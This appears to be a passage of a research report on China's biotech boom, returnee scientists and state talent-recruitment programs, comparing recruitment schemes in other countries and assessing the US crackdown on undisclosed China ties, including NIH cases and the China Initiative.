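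Hong Kong's stock exchange began letting biotech companies without revenue sell shares in 2018, too late to start the boom. At the end of 2025, 82 of these companies were still listed, with a combined value of $169 billion, according to Wang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Hong Kong-Listed Biotech Companies*. The rule probably encouraged early investors to fund more companies by giving them a way to cash out. But it has been an unreliable source of money. Only four biotech companies listed in 2024, and by the end of 2025 only 27 of the 82 were trading above the price at which they first sold shares. Licensing deals were already growing quickly in 2024, which suggests that foreign drug companies had replaced some of the missing money.

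The effect of venture capital is hard to separate from that of returnees because investors often backed companies that returnees had started. If a fund gives $20 million to a former Pfizer scientist, the trials that follow depend on both the money and the scientist. Venture funding had also been rising steadily before 2016, so it better explains why companies were ready than why trials suddenly took off.

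Low costs can't explain the timing of the boom either, because China was also cheap in 2010, when it ran fewer than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials. Wu and colleagues found that discovering a drug candidate in China costs 20 to 30 percent as much as in the United States, and a trial costs less than half as much per patient. These low costs probably made the boom bigger once the market and the approval system had changed, and they help to explain why Western companies buy Chinese drugs.

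Contract research firms, which do laboratory work and run trials for other companies, let a start-up develop a drug with very few employees. Wu and colleagues say that Chinese providers such as WuXi Biologics charge 30 to 50 percent of what Western competitors do and take 60 to 70 percent as long. This explanation also overlaps with the return of scientists. Ge Li, the chemist who founded the WuXi group's parent company in 2000, had earned his doctorate in the United States and worked at a biotech company in New Jersey.

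Most of the people doing this work trained in China, and no returnee-led company could have grown without them. Wu and colleagues attribute much of China's speed to its many engineers, who can design and test more versions of a drug in the same time. The number of graduates has grown for decades, so, like cost, it explains the boom's size better than its start.

Government research money is the least settled of the explanations. Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary of the study by Barwick and colleagues, concludes that industrial policy had little to do with the rise, because trials grew just as fast outside the cities that took part in Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced industries. That is a good test of one policy, but the government has others. *Balancing medical innovation and affordability in the new healthcare ecosystem in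 China* reports that a national science program has funded thousands of biotech start-ups since 2008. Wu and colleagues estimate that the government provided about 36 percent of China's spending on new drug research in 2025, compared with about 20 percent in the United States.

### What returnees change inside a company

Studies of other Chinese industries help show what returnees contribute to companies that hire them. *Returnees and Innovation* (Qiao, Ascani and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,499 companies on China's stock exchanges from 2002 to 2016. It used LinkedIn profiles and company records to count returnees, then compared returnees' share of the workforce with the number of patent applications.

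An increase of one standard deviation, or 0.22 percentage points, in the share of a company's employees who were returnees went with 17 percent more patent applications. In a company of 5,000 people, that would be 11 extra returnees. It is hard to believe that 11 people could raise a large company's patenting by a sixth. Many returnees in China don't use LinkedIn, so the true number was probably higher. Innovative companies also attract returnees. Qiao and colleagues accounted for differences between companies and looked at returnees who had arrived earlier, but they still warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

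Returnee managers had no clear effect on patents in China, but companies that had them obtained more patents in the United States. That fits the biotech industry, where executives who know Western regulators and buyers can help a company sell its drugs abroad. Work experience abroad mattered more than a foreign degree. A government that makes students come home as soon as they graduate, as some scholarship schemes do, may therefore lose much of the benefit of sending them abroad.

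These results may not carry over well to biotech start-ups, because the gains were mainly in large state-owned companies and in eastern China. *Intellectual Returnees as Drivers of Indigenous Innovation* (Luo, Lovely and Popp) also found gains in the solar panel industry, where companies whose leaders had international experience patented more and neighboring companies became more innovative too. Wider research suggests that inventors carry knowledge with them when they move. In *Global mobile inventors*, Bahar, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) found that inventors who had patented in a technology before moving to another country were 70 percent more likely to be among its pioneers there.

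### How much credit the recruitment programs deserve

Returnees deserve a large share of the credit for China's biotech boom. They were most of the leaders of its most successful companies, and had skills that were scarce in China when the insurance market opened. The programs that paid people to return deserve much less credit for the companies. Reports such as *How Innovative Is China in Biotechnology?* (Barbosu, 2024) list talent recruitment among the causes of the industry's growth, but nobody seems to have measured how many founders came back because of the programs.

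The timing suggests that Thousand Talents brought back few founders. Gan, Du and Yu all returned before it began. The return rate among Chinese who had gone abroad was already rising, from 15 percent in 2001 to more than 31 percent in 2006, according to *Tracking the Current Rise of Chinese Pharmaceutical Bionanotechnology*. Even the program's awards for entrepreneurs seem to have gone mostly to founders who were already back in China.

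By a rough calculation, the programs could have directly added only a small share of the growth in cancer trials. Barwick and colleagues attribute 24 percent of that growth to talent and research together. If returnees accounted for all of it, and programs caused a third of the returns, which is probably generous, the programs would account for 8 percent of the growth, or about 80 of the 1,004 extra trials in 2024. The figure could be higher if the returnees who came for awards were unusually important, but the careers of the leading founders provide no evidence of that.

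State recruitment probably helped the industry more through universities. Yigong Shi left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2008. In *Arnold J. Levine and my career development*, he recalls that Tsinghua hired about 110 life science faculty members by 2016, nearly quadrupling its life science community. Public money paid for those jobs, and professors like these trained the graduates whom biotech companies now hire. Some of those graduates are probably among the home-grown leaders of the newest companies, though no study seems to have traced them. A student who entered one of the new laboratories in 2012 would have finished a doctorate around 2017, too late to help found Innovent or BeOne but in time to join them.

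## What happened when other governments recruited scientists?

Other governments have persuaded established scientists to move, and most of the recruits seem to have stayed. There is much less evidence that they did better science after moving, or that their new colleagues benefited.

Four recruitment programs each paid for something different. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, launched in 2008, give a university 10 million Canadian dollars over seven years for each scientist it brings in, and the university has to match the money. ICREA, a foundation that the Catalan government started in 2001, hires scientists on permanent contracts and places them in Catalonia's universities and research centers. The Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT), the fund that drew Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins from Singapore to Houston, gives grants to Texas institutions that hire cancer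 researchers. King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia paid eminent scientists based abroad for posts that took up little of their time.

| | Texas (CPRIT) | Catalonia (ICREA) | Canada Excellence Research Chairs | King Abdulaziz University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | A full-time move | A permanent post | A full-time move and a large research team | A part-time affiliation |
| Money per recruit | About US$3 million | About €110,000 a year | C$10 million over seven years | No official figure |
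| Number of recruits | 351 by May 2026 | 303 in post at the end of 2025 | 29 in the first two rounds | 122 in 2014 |
| Program retention | Not published | Roughly 4 percent leave each year | 14 of 19 planned to stay | Most never moved |
| Output against a comparison group | None | None | About 0.2 more papers a year | None |
| Main criticism by evaluators | No independent evaluation | No independent evaluation | The money stops abruptly | Inflates university rankings |

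Of the four, only Canada has full published evaluations, and its own funding agencies ran them. The research council that houses the program's office produced the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs (CERC) Program* (2015) with the consultancy Science-Metrix. The evaluation staff of two councils wrote SSHRC/NSERC's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020) with another consultancy. Both evaluations recommended keeping the program, but data in the second cast doubt on some of its own conclusions. ICREA and CPRIT publish flattering figures about themselves, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of either.

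### Would they have come anyway?

Most of Canada's first 18 chairholders told the evaluators that they would not have moved to their university, or even to Canada, without the award. They had reason to avoid criticizing their funder, but the award is so large that their answer is believable. The first 29 chairholders all came from abroad. The winners had published 9.9 papers a year over the previous decade, compared with 6.8 for the nominees who lost.

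Even at that price, half of the universities surveyed in the first evaluation failed to get the scientist they originally wanted and nominated someone else. Part of the problem was that many chairs started about three years after their competition was announced, and some candidates took other jobs in the meantime. Canada then ran a much faster competition over the summer of 2017 for the Canada 150 Research Chairs, a one-time program for the country's 150th anniversary. Some candidates declined because they had too little time to decide whether to uproot their families.

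The first round of Excellence Chairs also included no women. The government then changed the rules on advertising, search committees and selection, and in the third round women won more than half of the chairs announced by 2019. Universities had presumably overlooked good female candidates before.

ICREA is partly a way to keep scientists who already work in Spain. According to ICREA's *Key Figures*, 53 percent of its professors came from abroad. Some of the others might have left without it, as the bioinformatician Toni Gabaldón says he would have in Ara's *The extraordinary league that attracts the world's best scientists to Catalonia* (2026). In the same article, the paleoanthropologist Ashley Hammond, who left New York in 2025, says her Catalan husband wanted to go home, but they had agreed to move only if she won a prestigious research post with funding. Her move depended on both the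 family tie and the program. Such combinations are probably common, which makes any count of recruits who came because of a program a little arbitrary.

Texas has counted the most recruits, with 351 in CPRIT's *Real Momentum* (2026). Institutions in Houston had recruited over 125 of them with more than $390 million, or about $3 million per recruit, according to InnovationMap's *Attracting talent*. The Cancer Letter's *CPRIT awards $56M in grants* describes separate grants for senior scientists, promising younger ones and people starting their first faculty job. Many recruits come from other states, so those states often lose the scientists Texas gains.

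Some grants may not have brought anyone to Texas. One grant reported in The Cancer Letter's *CPRIT awards seven grants, totaling $23 million* gave a Houston university $2 million to hire a researcher from MD Anderson Cancer Center, which is also in Houston. It was the researcher's first faculty post, and they might otherwise have taken one in another state. But the hire should not be counted as a recruit to Texas in the same way as one from Britain.

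### Permanent posts and fixed terms

Three of Canada's first 29 chairholders left before their awards ended. One of them was among the 19 in the first round. Of the 18 others in that round, who completed or nearly completed their terms, 14 planned to stay at their university. The other four were not necessarily leaving, and any doubts were mostly about future funding and whether the university would keep supporting the research. When the Canada 150 chairs were ending in 2025, 20 were still active and most intended to stay, according to University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending*. Both findings are about what chairholders intended, and nobody seems to have published a count of where they went.

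ICREA doesn't publish a retention rate either, but its head counts allow a rough estimate. It had 273 professors in 2021, according to ICREA (2022), and 303 at the end of 2025. It hires about 20 people a year, or 80 over those four years, so about 50 must have left. That is 12 or 13 a year, or a little over 4 percent of its professors. If ICREA hired 25 a year, the rate would be about 6 percent. Retirements probably account for much of this, since 8 percent of the professors are 65 or older. For comparison, a study cited in SSHRC/NSERC's evaluation found annual turnover of 4 to 10 percent among economics professors.

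A group that loses 4 percent of its members a year still has about 75 percent of them after seven years, almost the same as Canada's 14 out of 19. This crude comparison gives no sign that permanent contracts keep people much longer than large temporary grants. Andreu Mas-Colell, the minister who created ICREA, argues in Ara (2026) that a government can't expect to hire established scientists on contracts of three or five years. Singapore did so at Biopolis, but it had to offer far more research money than most scientists could get at home.

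Permanent posts cost much less. ICREA's budget for 2026 is €40 million, and 84.4 percent of its 2025 budget went to the professors, according to ICREA's *Balanç social 2025* (2026). If that share hasn't changed, each professor costs about €110,000 a year, or less than €800,000 over seven years. At recent exchange rates, C$10 million would pay for several such professors for that long.

But unlike Canada, which guaranteed research money and then stopped paying it, ICREA mostly pays salaries, and its professors have to win research money elsewhere. An ICREA post is therefore most attractive to scientists whose research needs little money or who are good at winning grants. Antonio Acín, a theoretical physicist who moved to Barcelona from Geneva, told Ara that returning was perhaps simpler for someone in his field because theorists need less funding. ICREA also reviews its professors every five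 years, and Gabaldón says they must pass to renew their positions.

Canadian chairholders and their universities complained that seven years was too short to build a large program, especially after delays in setting up laboratories, and that the money ended too suddenly. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist who left Harvard for Toronto as a Canada 150 chair, built a laboratory of more than 40 people. In 2025 he expected it to shrink to 10 people by the following year, because his two Canadian chairs and his American funding were ending. Canada has since extended the Excellence award to eight years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Excellence Research Chairs and Canada 150 Research Chairs Administration Guide*. The extra year postpones the loss of funding but doesn't prevent it.

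The chairholders' staff and students were much more mobile than the chairholders. Of former team members who had found jobs, 45 percent were working outside Canada. Among those who had come from abroad to join a team and later left it, only about a quarter stayed in Canada. Students and postdocs often move, so this doesn't reflect badly on the program, but a government that pays for tacit knowledge should expect much of it to leave with them.

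### What C$10 million bought

Canada's chairholders published 11.6 papers a year before the award and 14.2 afterwards, a gain of 2.6. The evaluators compared them with holders of a smaller federal award, the senior Canada Research Chair, which pays C$200,000 a year for seven years, or C$1.4 million. Some of these professors had also come from abroad, and their output rose from 8.6 papers a year to 11.0, a gain of 2.4. The first group's gain was only about 0.2 papers a year larger, although each person received an extra C$8.6 million plus the university's matching money. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the two groups published at different rates before their awards.

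The evaluators suggest that the gains were modest because moving a laboratory takes time, risky research is slow to show results, and the chairholders were already world-class scientists with large grants. The time spent moving doesn't explain why the chairholders did only slightly better than the comparison group, who had also moved to Canada, though a bigger laboratory may take longer to set up.

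The evaluators also warn against comparing cost per paper, because counting only the chairholder's publications leaves out some of the team's work. But elsewhere they say it is reasonable to assume that most team members would list the chairholder as a coauthor. If so, few papers would be missing from the count.

Citations are more favorable to the program. The share of the chairholders' papers that were among the most cited tenth in their fields rose from 24.6 to 27.5 percent, while the share for the comparison professors from abroad fell from 20.9 to 18.8 percent. Multiplying these shares by the number of papers gives about 2.9 highly cited papers a year before the award and 3.9 after it for the chairholders, compared with 1.8 and 2.1 for the others. The larger award was thus associated with an additional 0.8 highly cited papers a year. This is the best evidence that the money improved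 the research, but it comes from about two dozen people, so one or two outstanding careers could change the average.

Recruitment awards seem to help scientists less if they already have a laboratory. China's young recruits, who had mostly lacked their own grants and staff, gained more than Canada's senior recruits, who had plenty of both before they moved. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

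Few of the results went beyond universities. The chairholders reported 2,336 research outputs for 2016 and 2017, including 29 patents and 12 public policy or government publications. The evaluators also criticized universities for making vague promises about what would happen after the award, and some university officials said that giving so much to one team had caused tension among the faculty. The privileges given to Chinese returnees caused similar resentment.

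ICREA's professors look more impressive only because they are compared with whole universities. They published 2,185 papers in 2022, and almost a third were in the most cited tenth of their fields, a higher share than at MIT or Harvard, according to L'Unilateral's *Nova convocatòria ICREA per atreure investigadors d'excel·lència internacional* (2024). A few hundred scientists chosen by international panels should beat a university's average, and MIT's best few hundred people could match that result.

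ICREA also says that by 2021 its professors had cost a total of €343 million and won three times that amount in competitive funding. Other scientists in Catalonia would probably have won some of that money anyway. Grants from the European Research Council, which a quarter of the professors hold, are a clearer gain because they come from outside Spain.

Its claim to have created 27,000 jobs is harder to accept. At an average of 6.3 jobs per professor, 273 professors would support about 1,700 jobs at any one time, so the 27,000 seems to include the same jobs counted again every year.

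CPRIT's figures have the same weakness. It reports that its grantees raised $12.45 billion in follow-on funding, against $3.72 billion in awards, but that total includes money raised by companies and researchers who were already in Texas. An earlier edition, *Real Momentum* (2025), notes that the state has gone from one to three comprehensive cancer centers, a designation given by the US National Cancer Institute. Recruits may well have helped, but testing that would require a comparison with states that have no such fund.

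### Did colleagues gain?

Canada's host universities published about 92 papers a year in the chairholders' fields, roughly 10 more than similar universities in Canada and abroad. When the evaluators removed the chairholders' papers, the figure fell to 81, about the same as at the similar universities. A few exceptional teams also accounted for most of the original lead. The evaluation's conclusion that the program had a significant positive effect on its host institutions is true only in the sense that each one gained a productive professor. The calculation shows no gain for colleagues who didn't publish with the chairholder, and it can't measure gains to those who did, because it also removes their joint papers.

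*Stars as catalysts*, a study of 1.4 million publications from Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, found larger effects. Four years after a star scientist arrived, the department's output, excluding the star's own work, was 12 to 25 percent higher. Individual scientists who were already there published about 5 percent more, adjusted for quality, and those who worked with the star gained much more. The difference between the departmental and individual gains suggests that much of the improvement came from later hires, as in American evolutionary biology departments.

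Germany's results are closer to Canada's. Coda-Zabetta, Lissoni and Miguelez (2024) studied the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, which has paid top scholars to move to German universities since 2008. They compared departments that recruited a winner with others, before and after the move. International coauthorship and the hiring of good researchers from abroad improved in the social sciences, but in other fields the effects were absent or negative. Evidence from several countries therefore shows gains to coauthors, but wider gains to a department appear only in some places.

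The strength of the host institution may explain part of the difference. About 70 percent of the senior researchers involved in Canada's first chairs were already at the university when the chair began. Those colleagues made it easier to recruit a star, but the American data suggested that strong departments gain less from one. Canada still favors strong institutions. Its 15 leading research universities received 54 of the 64 chairs reported in University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*.

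Building from nothing, as Singapore largely did at Biopolis, offers more room for improvement but is slower and more expensive. Catalonia took a middle course by placing ICREA professors in research centers that the government was creating at the same time. Acín says the photonics institute was still very new when he joined it in 2003. Because ICREA and the centers developed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to Catalonia's success.

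### Paying for a name

King Abdulaziz University appeared to have one of the world's strongest faculties in 2014, partly because many highly cited researchers listed it as a second affiliation. Lutz Bornmann and Johann Bauer, of Germany's Max Planck Society, found that 163 highly cited researchers listed it as a main or second affiliation, more than any other institution except the University of California system, with 198. Another analysis, by Yves Gingras of the University of Quebec, found that 122 researchers gave it only as a second affiliation, according to Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* (2014).

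A 2011 investigation by the journal *Science* found that Saudi universities were offering highly cited researchers well-paid adjunct posts, which required very little time on campus, in return for listing the university as an affiliation. The Shanghai ranking of universities counts highly cited researchers, so each one could raise a university's position. Bornmann and Bauer concluded that universities could manipulate rankings this way, and proposed counting only main affiliations.

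Nobody seems to have measured what Saudi students or scientists learned from these researchers, but it was probably little, since the posts required so little time on campus. China's part-time recruits, by contrast, had to promise two months a year in the country. The Saudi program is one extreme case, so it is weak evidence against part-time appointments in general, but it shows how badly a count of famous names can mislead when a program's managers choose the measure.

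Saudi Arabia also built a university that hires full-time faculty, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), which opened in 2009. According to KAUST (2025), it had 16 people on the 2025 list of highly cited researchers, including 15 of its 185 faculty, and they made up 59 percent of the national total. That implies about 27 in the whole country, far fewer than the 163 who listed King Abdulaziz University alone in 2014, even though the worldwide list had more than doubled in length. The newer figure probably counts only main affiliations. If so, few of the 163 affiliations led to a highly cited scientist working mainly in Saudi Arabia.

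## Were the programs a channel for espionage, and what did the crackdown do?

Some recruits and applicants stole trade secrets, but most of the wrongdoing on the public record was scientists hiding money or second jobs in China from their American employers and funders. The US crackdown that began in 2018 caught many of them. It also led to prosecutions that failed in court, and it seems to have made a much larger group of scientists less productive and more inclined to leave.

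Public debate often confuses legal transfer of know-how, undisclosed foreign funding and theft of trade secrets, which the law treats very differently. A cancer biologist in Houston who spends every July in a Shanghai laboratory could be involved in any of them. If her employer has approved the trip and she teaches the students there a technique, she is legally doing what a recruitment program pays for. If she leaves her Shanghai salary and grant off an application for American research money, she may be committing a crime, even though she has shared no secrets. If she copies a company's unpublished manufacturing process for her Chinese partners, she is stealing. The theft is economic espionage only if she intends it to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will.

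Legal transfers of knowledge may matter most. In 2022 the intelligence firm Strider identified more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later went to work in China, some on military technology. A government can reasonably worry about that, but a scientist who moves home with the knowledge she has gained has usually broken no law.

### What the Senate alleged

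The fullest official accusation came in November 2019 from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in a bipartisan report called *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Its staff read contracts that Thousand Talents members signed with Chinese institutions. Some barred the scientist from disclosing the arrangement, and some required Chinese permission to end it. Others gave the scientist reasons to hide the arrangement from American funders, or to set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated work under way in the United States. The subcommittee also described a program member who took more than 30,000 files from a US national laboratory without permission before leaving for China.

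It also criticized the FBI, which had taken nearly two years to pass on what it knew to the agencies that award research grants.

The contracts are good evidence that some host institutions asked for secrecy, a practice that is hard to defend. They are weaker evidence about the typical recruit, because the subcommittee relied heavily on examples that federal agencies had found while looking for misconduct. A contract also records what a scientist promised, which can differ a lot from what the scientist did.

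Beijing rejected the accusation. China had said it was trying to build an innovative economy and help talented people move, while respecting intellectual property, according to the 2023 Reuters investigation of Qiming, the program that largely replaced Thousand Talents. That is a fair description of the programs' published rules, but it doesn't explain the secrecy clauses.

American critics of the crackdown accepted more of the Senate's case than Beijing did. In its *Testimony on "Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans"* (2019), the Asian American civil rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC acknowledged that the Chinese government sometimes engages in economic espionage, but warned the subcommittee about FBI surveillance, racial profiling and false prosecutions.

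### The biomedical record

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, has published the best numbers. Its staff compared scientists' grant forms with the employers and funders named in their papers, and wrote to a university when they didn't match. Other cases came from the FBI or from disclosures to the agency.

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 12, 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted the institutions of 273. China was the country of concern in about 89 percent of those 273 cases.

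| Finding or outcome | Scientists | Share of the 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51% |
| Undisclosed equity, patent or other financial interest | 54 | 20% |
| No violation | 10 | 4% |
| Dismissed or resigned | 122 | 45% |
| Kept their jobs, but their institution barred them from NIH grants | 57 | 21% |
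| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

Every violation in NIH's table is a failure to disclose, and none of the three convictions was for theft. Charles Lieber of Harvard lied to federal investigators and hid income. Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University filed a false tax return and got probation. Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University lied on grant applications and went to prison for 37 months. Three civil settlements, two with the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan and one with Cleveland Clinic, also involved undisclosed foreign support. The government recovered money or agreed on repayment in 55 cases, for a total of $39.6 million.

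NIH doesn't give the total number of people charged, and its conviction count leaves out cases that failed. Prosecutors charged Qing Wang, a former Cleveland Clinic geneticist, in 2020 and dropped the case a year later.

These figures can't show that theft was rare. Comparing grant forms with published papers is a good way to detect an undisclosed second job, but it would not reveal a stolen file. Prosecutors may also choose a disclosure charge because it is easier to prove than theft. But most university biology is meant for publication within a year or two, so there is less to steal than in a company.

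There were some thefts in biomedicine. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio, stole trade secrets about isolating exosomes, tiny particles that cells release, and started a company in China to sell kits based on those secrets. Both went to prison. According to prosecutors, Chen had also applied to several Chinese talent programs.

Most of the 122 scientists who lost their jobs did so without a public accusation or a trial. Early departures were often quiet, and Hou's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* described universities that let people go this way and refunded grant money to the NIH. In June 2020, Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* put the number of lost jobs at 54, when 399 scientists were of "possible concern" to the agency. About 19 percent of the 399 had already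 been cleared, so suspicion was much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the table suggests.

New cases peaked in 2019 and have declined since. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIH had counted 263 cases by the end of 2024, only ten more than a year and a half earlier. Scientists have probably learned to report their foreign ties, but China also stopped publishing the names of recruits, which makes undisclosed awards harder to find.

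### Were the reviews biased?

About three-quarters of the 273 scientists were Asian. NIH's explanation is that China's programs mostly recruited people of Chinese origin, which is true.

*Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found no significant difference between races in the share of cases that turned up a serious violation. If officials had been pursuing Asian scientists on thinner evidence, one would expect that share to be lower in their cases. Cases involving China were also no more likely to end in a violation than those involving other countries.

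This result is reassuring about how NIH treated the cases it opened, but it is much weaker evidence about how NIH chose them. The test included only scientists who had been accused, so it couldn't count those who broke the rules without being accused. A scientist who fails to report a paid professorship in Munich breaks the same rule as one who fails to report a post in Wuhan, but hardly anyone was looking for undisclosed posts in Munich.

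Scientists also had trouble defending themselves. The university receives the grant, so it usually answers the allegation. People who spoke to GAO said universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of the scientist's interests. NIH officials said scientists could appeal on their own, but none had.

### Two cancer centers

The best-known dismissals were at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. NIH wrote to the hospital in 2018 about five faculty members, and by April 2019 three of them were losing their jobs. According to documents that *Science* and the Houston Chronicle obtained, one researcher had emailed a confidential grant application to a scientist in China. Sharing an application under review is more serious than submitting an incomplete form, because the application contains someone else's unpublished ideas.

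Xifeng Wu's case was much less clear. She was an epidemiologist who had spent most of her career at MD Anderson before resigning in early 2019. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that she had let office staff and junior colleagues help with confidential grant reviews and had not reported all of her honorary posts in China. Nobody charged her with stealing anything. She became dean of public health at Zhejiang University.

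Six researchers, including the chief executive, Alan List, and the center director, Thomas Sellers, left Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida in December 2019 over undisclosed ties to Thousand Talents. Moffitt had found the ties in its own review and reported them. It said at the time that it had no sign anyone had compromised its research. The group was mainly white, unlike most of the scientists in NIH's record, which shows that China's programs did recruit some people with no family connection to the country.

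Moffitt's case also shows why non-disclosure matters even without theft. The people running the hospital were supposed to enforce its rules on outside income. If a hospital's leaders take undisclosed payments themselves, employees and funders can't trust their decisions about where the hospital's research goes.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft and economic espionage. One of its stated goals was to deal with researchers whom China had persuaded to transfer technology, and much of its work soon involved university scientists.

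In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade secret theft as well as espionage. About half of the new cases in 2020 were about research integrity, mostly failures to disclose ties to China. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still open.

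Several of the university cases fell apart:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. An FBI agent had admitted at the trial that he had used false information about Hu.
- Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced charges that he had hidden Chinese ties from the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after concluding that they couldn't prove it.
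- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost at trial in 2022. The judge threw out three of the four guilty verdicts, and an appeals court overturned the last one in 2024.

Hu and Tao won partly because the government had trouble showing that anyone had been cheated, since their funders had received the research they paid for. Leaving information off a form may break a university's rules, but to prove a federal crime, prosecutors had to show that the omission was deliberate and could have affected a funding decision.

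The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

The initiative also had successes, at least one of them closely tied to a recruitment program. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans to start a company in China, and she planned to win a Thousand Talents award as part of the effort. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021 and a judge sentenced her to 14 years, although an appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. Her case is the strongest evidence that an award could reward theft. But she worked in industry, where there were valuable secrets to steal, and most academic recruits did not.

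### Charles Lieber

Lieber, a Harvard chemist known for making wires a few billionths of a meter thick, was the most eminent scientist the crackdown convicted. He had received more than $15 million in federal grants. According to prosecutors, Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month plus living expenses, and to give him over $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. The contract said he would work for the university at least nine months a year.

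He can't have done that while running a large group at Harvard, and nobody seems to have expected him to. The extravagant terms suggest that the Wuhan university was mostly paying for his name and an occasional visit, much as Saudi Arabia's King Abdulaziz University did with its part-time professors.

Joining Thousand Talents was legal, but Lieber committed a crime by denying it to Defense Department investigators and NIH, and by hiding the money from the tax authorities. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. He served two days in prison and six months of house arrest, Fox News reported.

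In April 2025 Lieber became a full-time professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, according to Tsinghua SIGS, with a second appointment at the Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation. He also leads a state-funded institute there that works on connecting brains to computers. Reuters (2026) found that Shenzhen's government provides the academy's whole budget, which rose nearly 18 percent this year to about $153 million. John Donoghue, a Brown University neuroscientist and pioneer of the field, told Reuters that the technology requires research on primates, which faces regulatory and funding obstacles in the United States, and that China's support would be very attractive.

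The prosecution therefore helped China get more of Lieber's work than it had under the Wuhan contract. His American career was over, so an offer he might have ignored in 2015 was probably the best he could get. This doesn't mean prosecutors should have let him lie to investigators, but if the purpose was to keep his knowledge out of China, the case had the opposite effect. Xifeng Wu likewise left for Zhejiang after coming under investigation in the United States.

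### The effect on other scientists

The crackdown also affected scientists whom nobody had accused. The main study of their work, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, analyzed the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. It compared American scientists who had previously worked with people in China with others whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. Because both groups did international research, the comparison controls for much of what sets such scientists apart.

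After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published only slightly fewer papers, but citations to their work fell by 7 percent relative to the other group, according to an early version of the study covered in Times Higher Education's *China crackdown ‘hit US scientists’ research quality’*. The estimate had risen to 10 percent by the time the study was ready for publication in *PNAS*, ABC 17 News reported. Scientists with Asian surnames seemed to be affected more.

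A 7 percent loss is small for one scientist, but it adds up across a profession. If 30,000 scientists each lost 7 percent of their citations, the total loss would equal all the citations of 2,100 average scientists, which is many times the number who lost their jobs.

The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret. China closed its borders in 2020, so American scientists who relied on Chinese students or laboratories would have struggled even without NIH's letters. Jia and her coauthors found that the decline was greater in fields that had received more NIH money, which points to the investigations, since the effect of border closures should not have depended on NIH funding. But the decline was also greater in fields with more US–China collaboration, and the pandemic would explain that just as well.

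Citations may also exaggerate the damage because researchers tend to cite work from their own country. An American who stops writing papers with people in Beijing will probably be cited less in China, even if her research is as good as before.

The losses also did not clearly benefit the United States relative to China. In the fields most exposed to the investigations, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world, according to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*. Scientists told Jia and her colleagues in interviews that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners and had lost access to talented people and equipment as a result.

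*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the sociologist Yu Xie and his coauthors, reports a survey from the winter of 2021–22 of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had applied for federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid them. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

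The true shares may be lower, because frightened people were probably more likely to answer, especially since the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, had helped to organize the survey. Thinking about leaving is also a much smaller step than leaving. But a professor who stops applying for federal money damages her own laboratory, and the 45 percent figure would be worrying even if the true share were half that.

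Xie and his colleagues tracked actual departures of scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers. They found that the number leaving the United States rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. This before-and-after figure has no comparison group, and departures had already been rising for years. China was also recruiting harder, as the record 2017 round of its youth program showed. The crackdown probably accounts for part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

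If the crackdown was meant to stop China from acquiring American expertise, these departures count against it. A scientist who moves permanently to China passes on more know-how than one who visits each summer, and does so legally.

### The rules now

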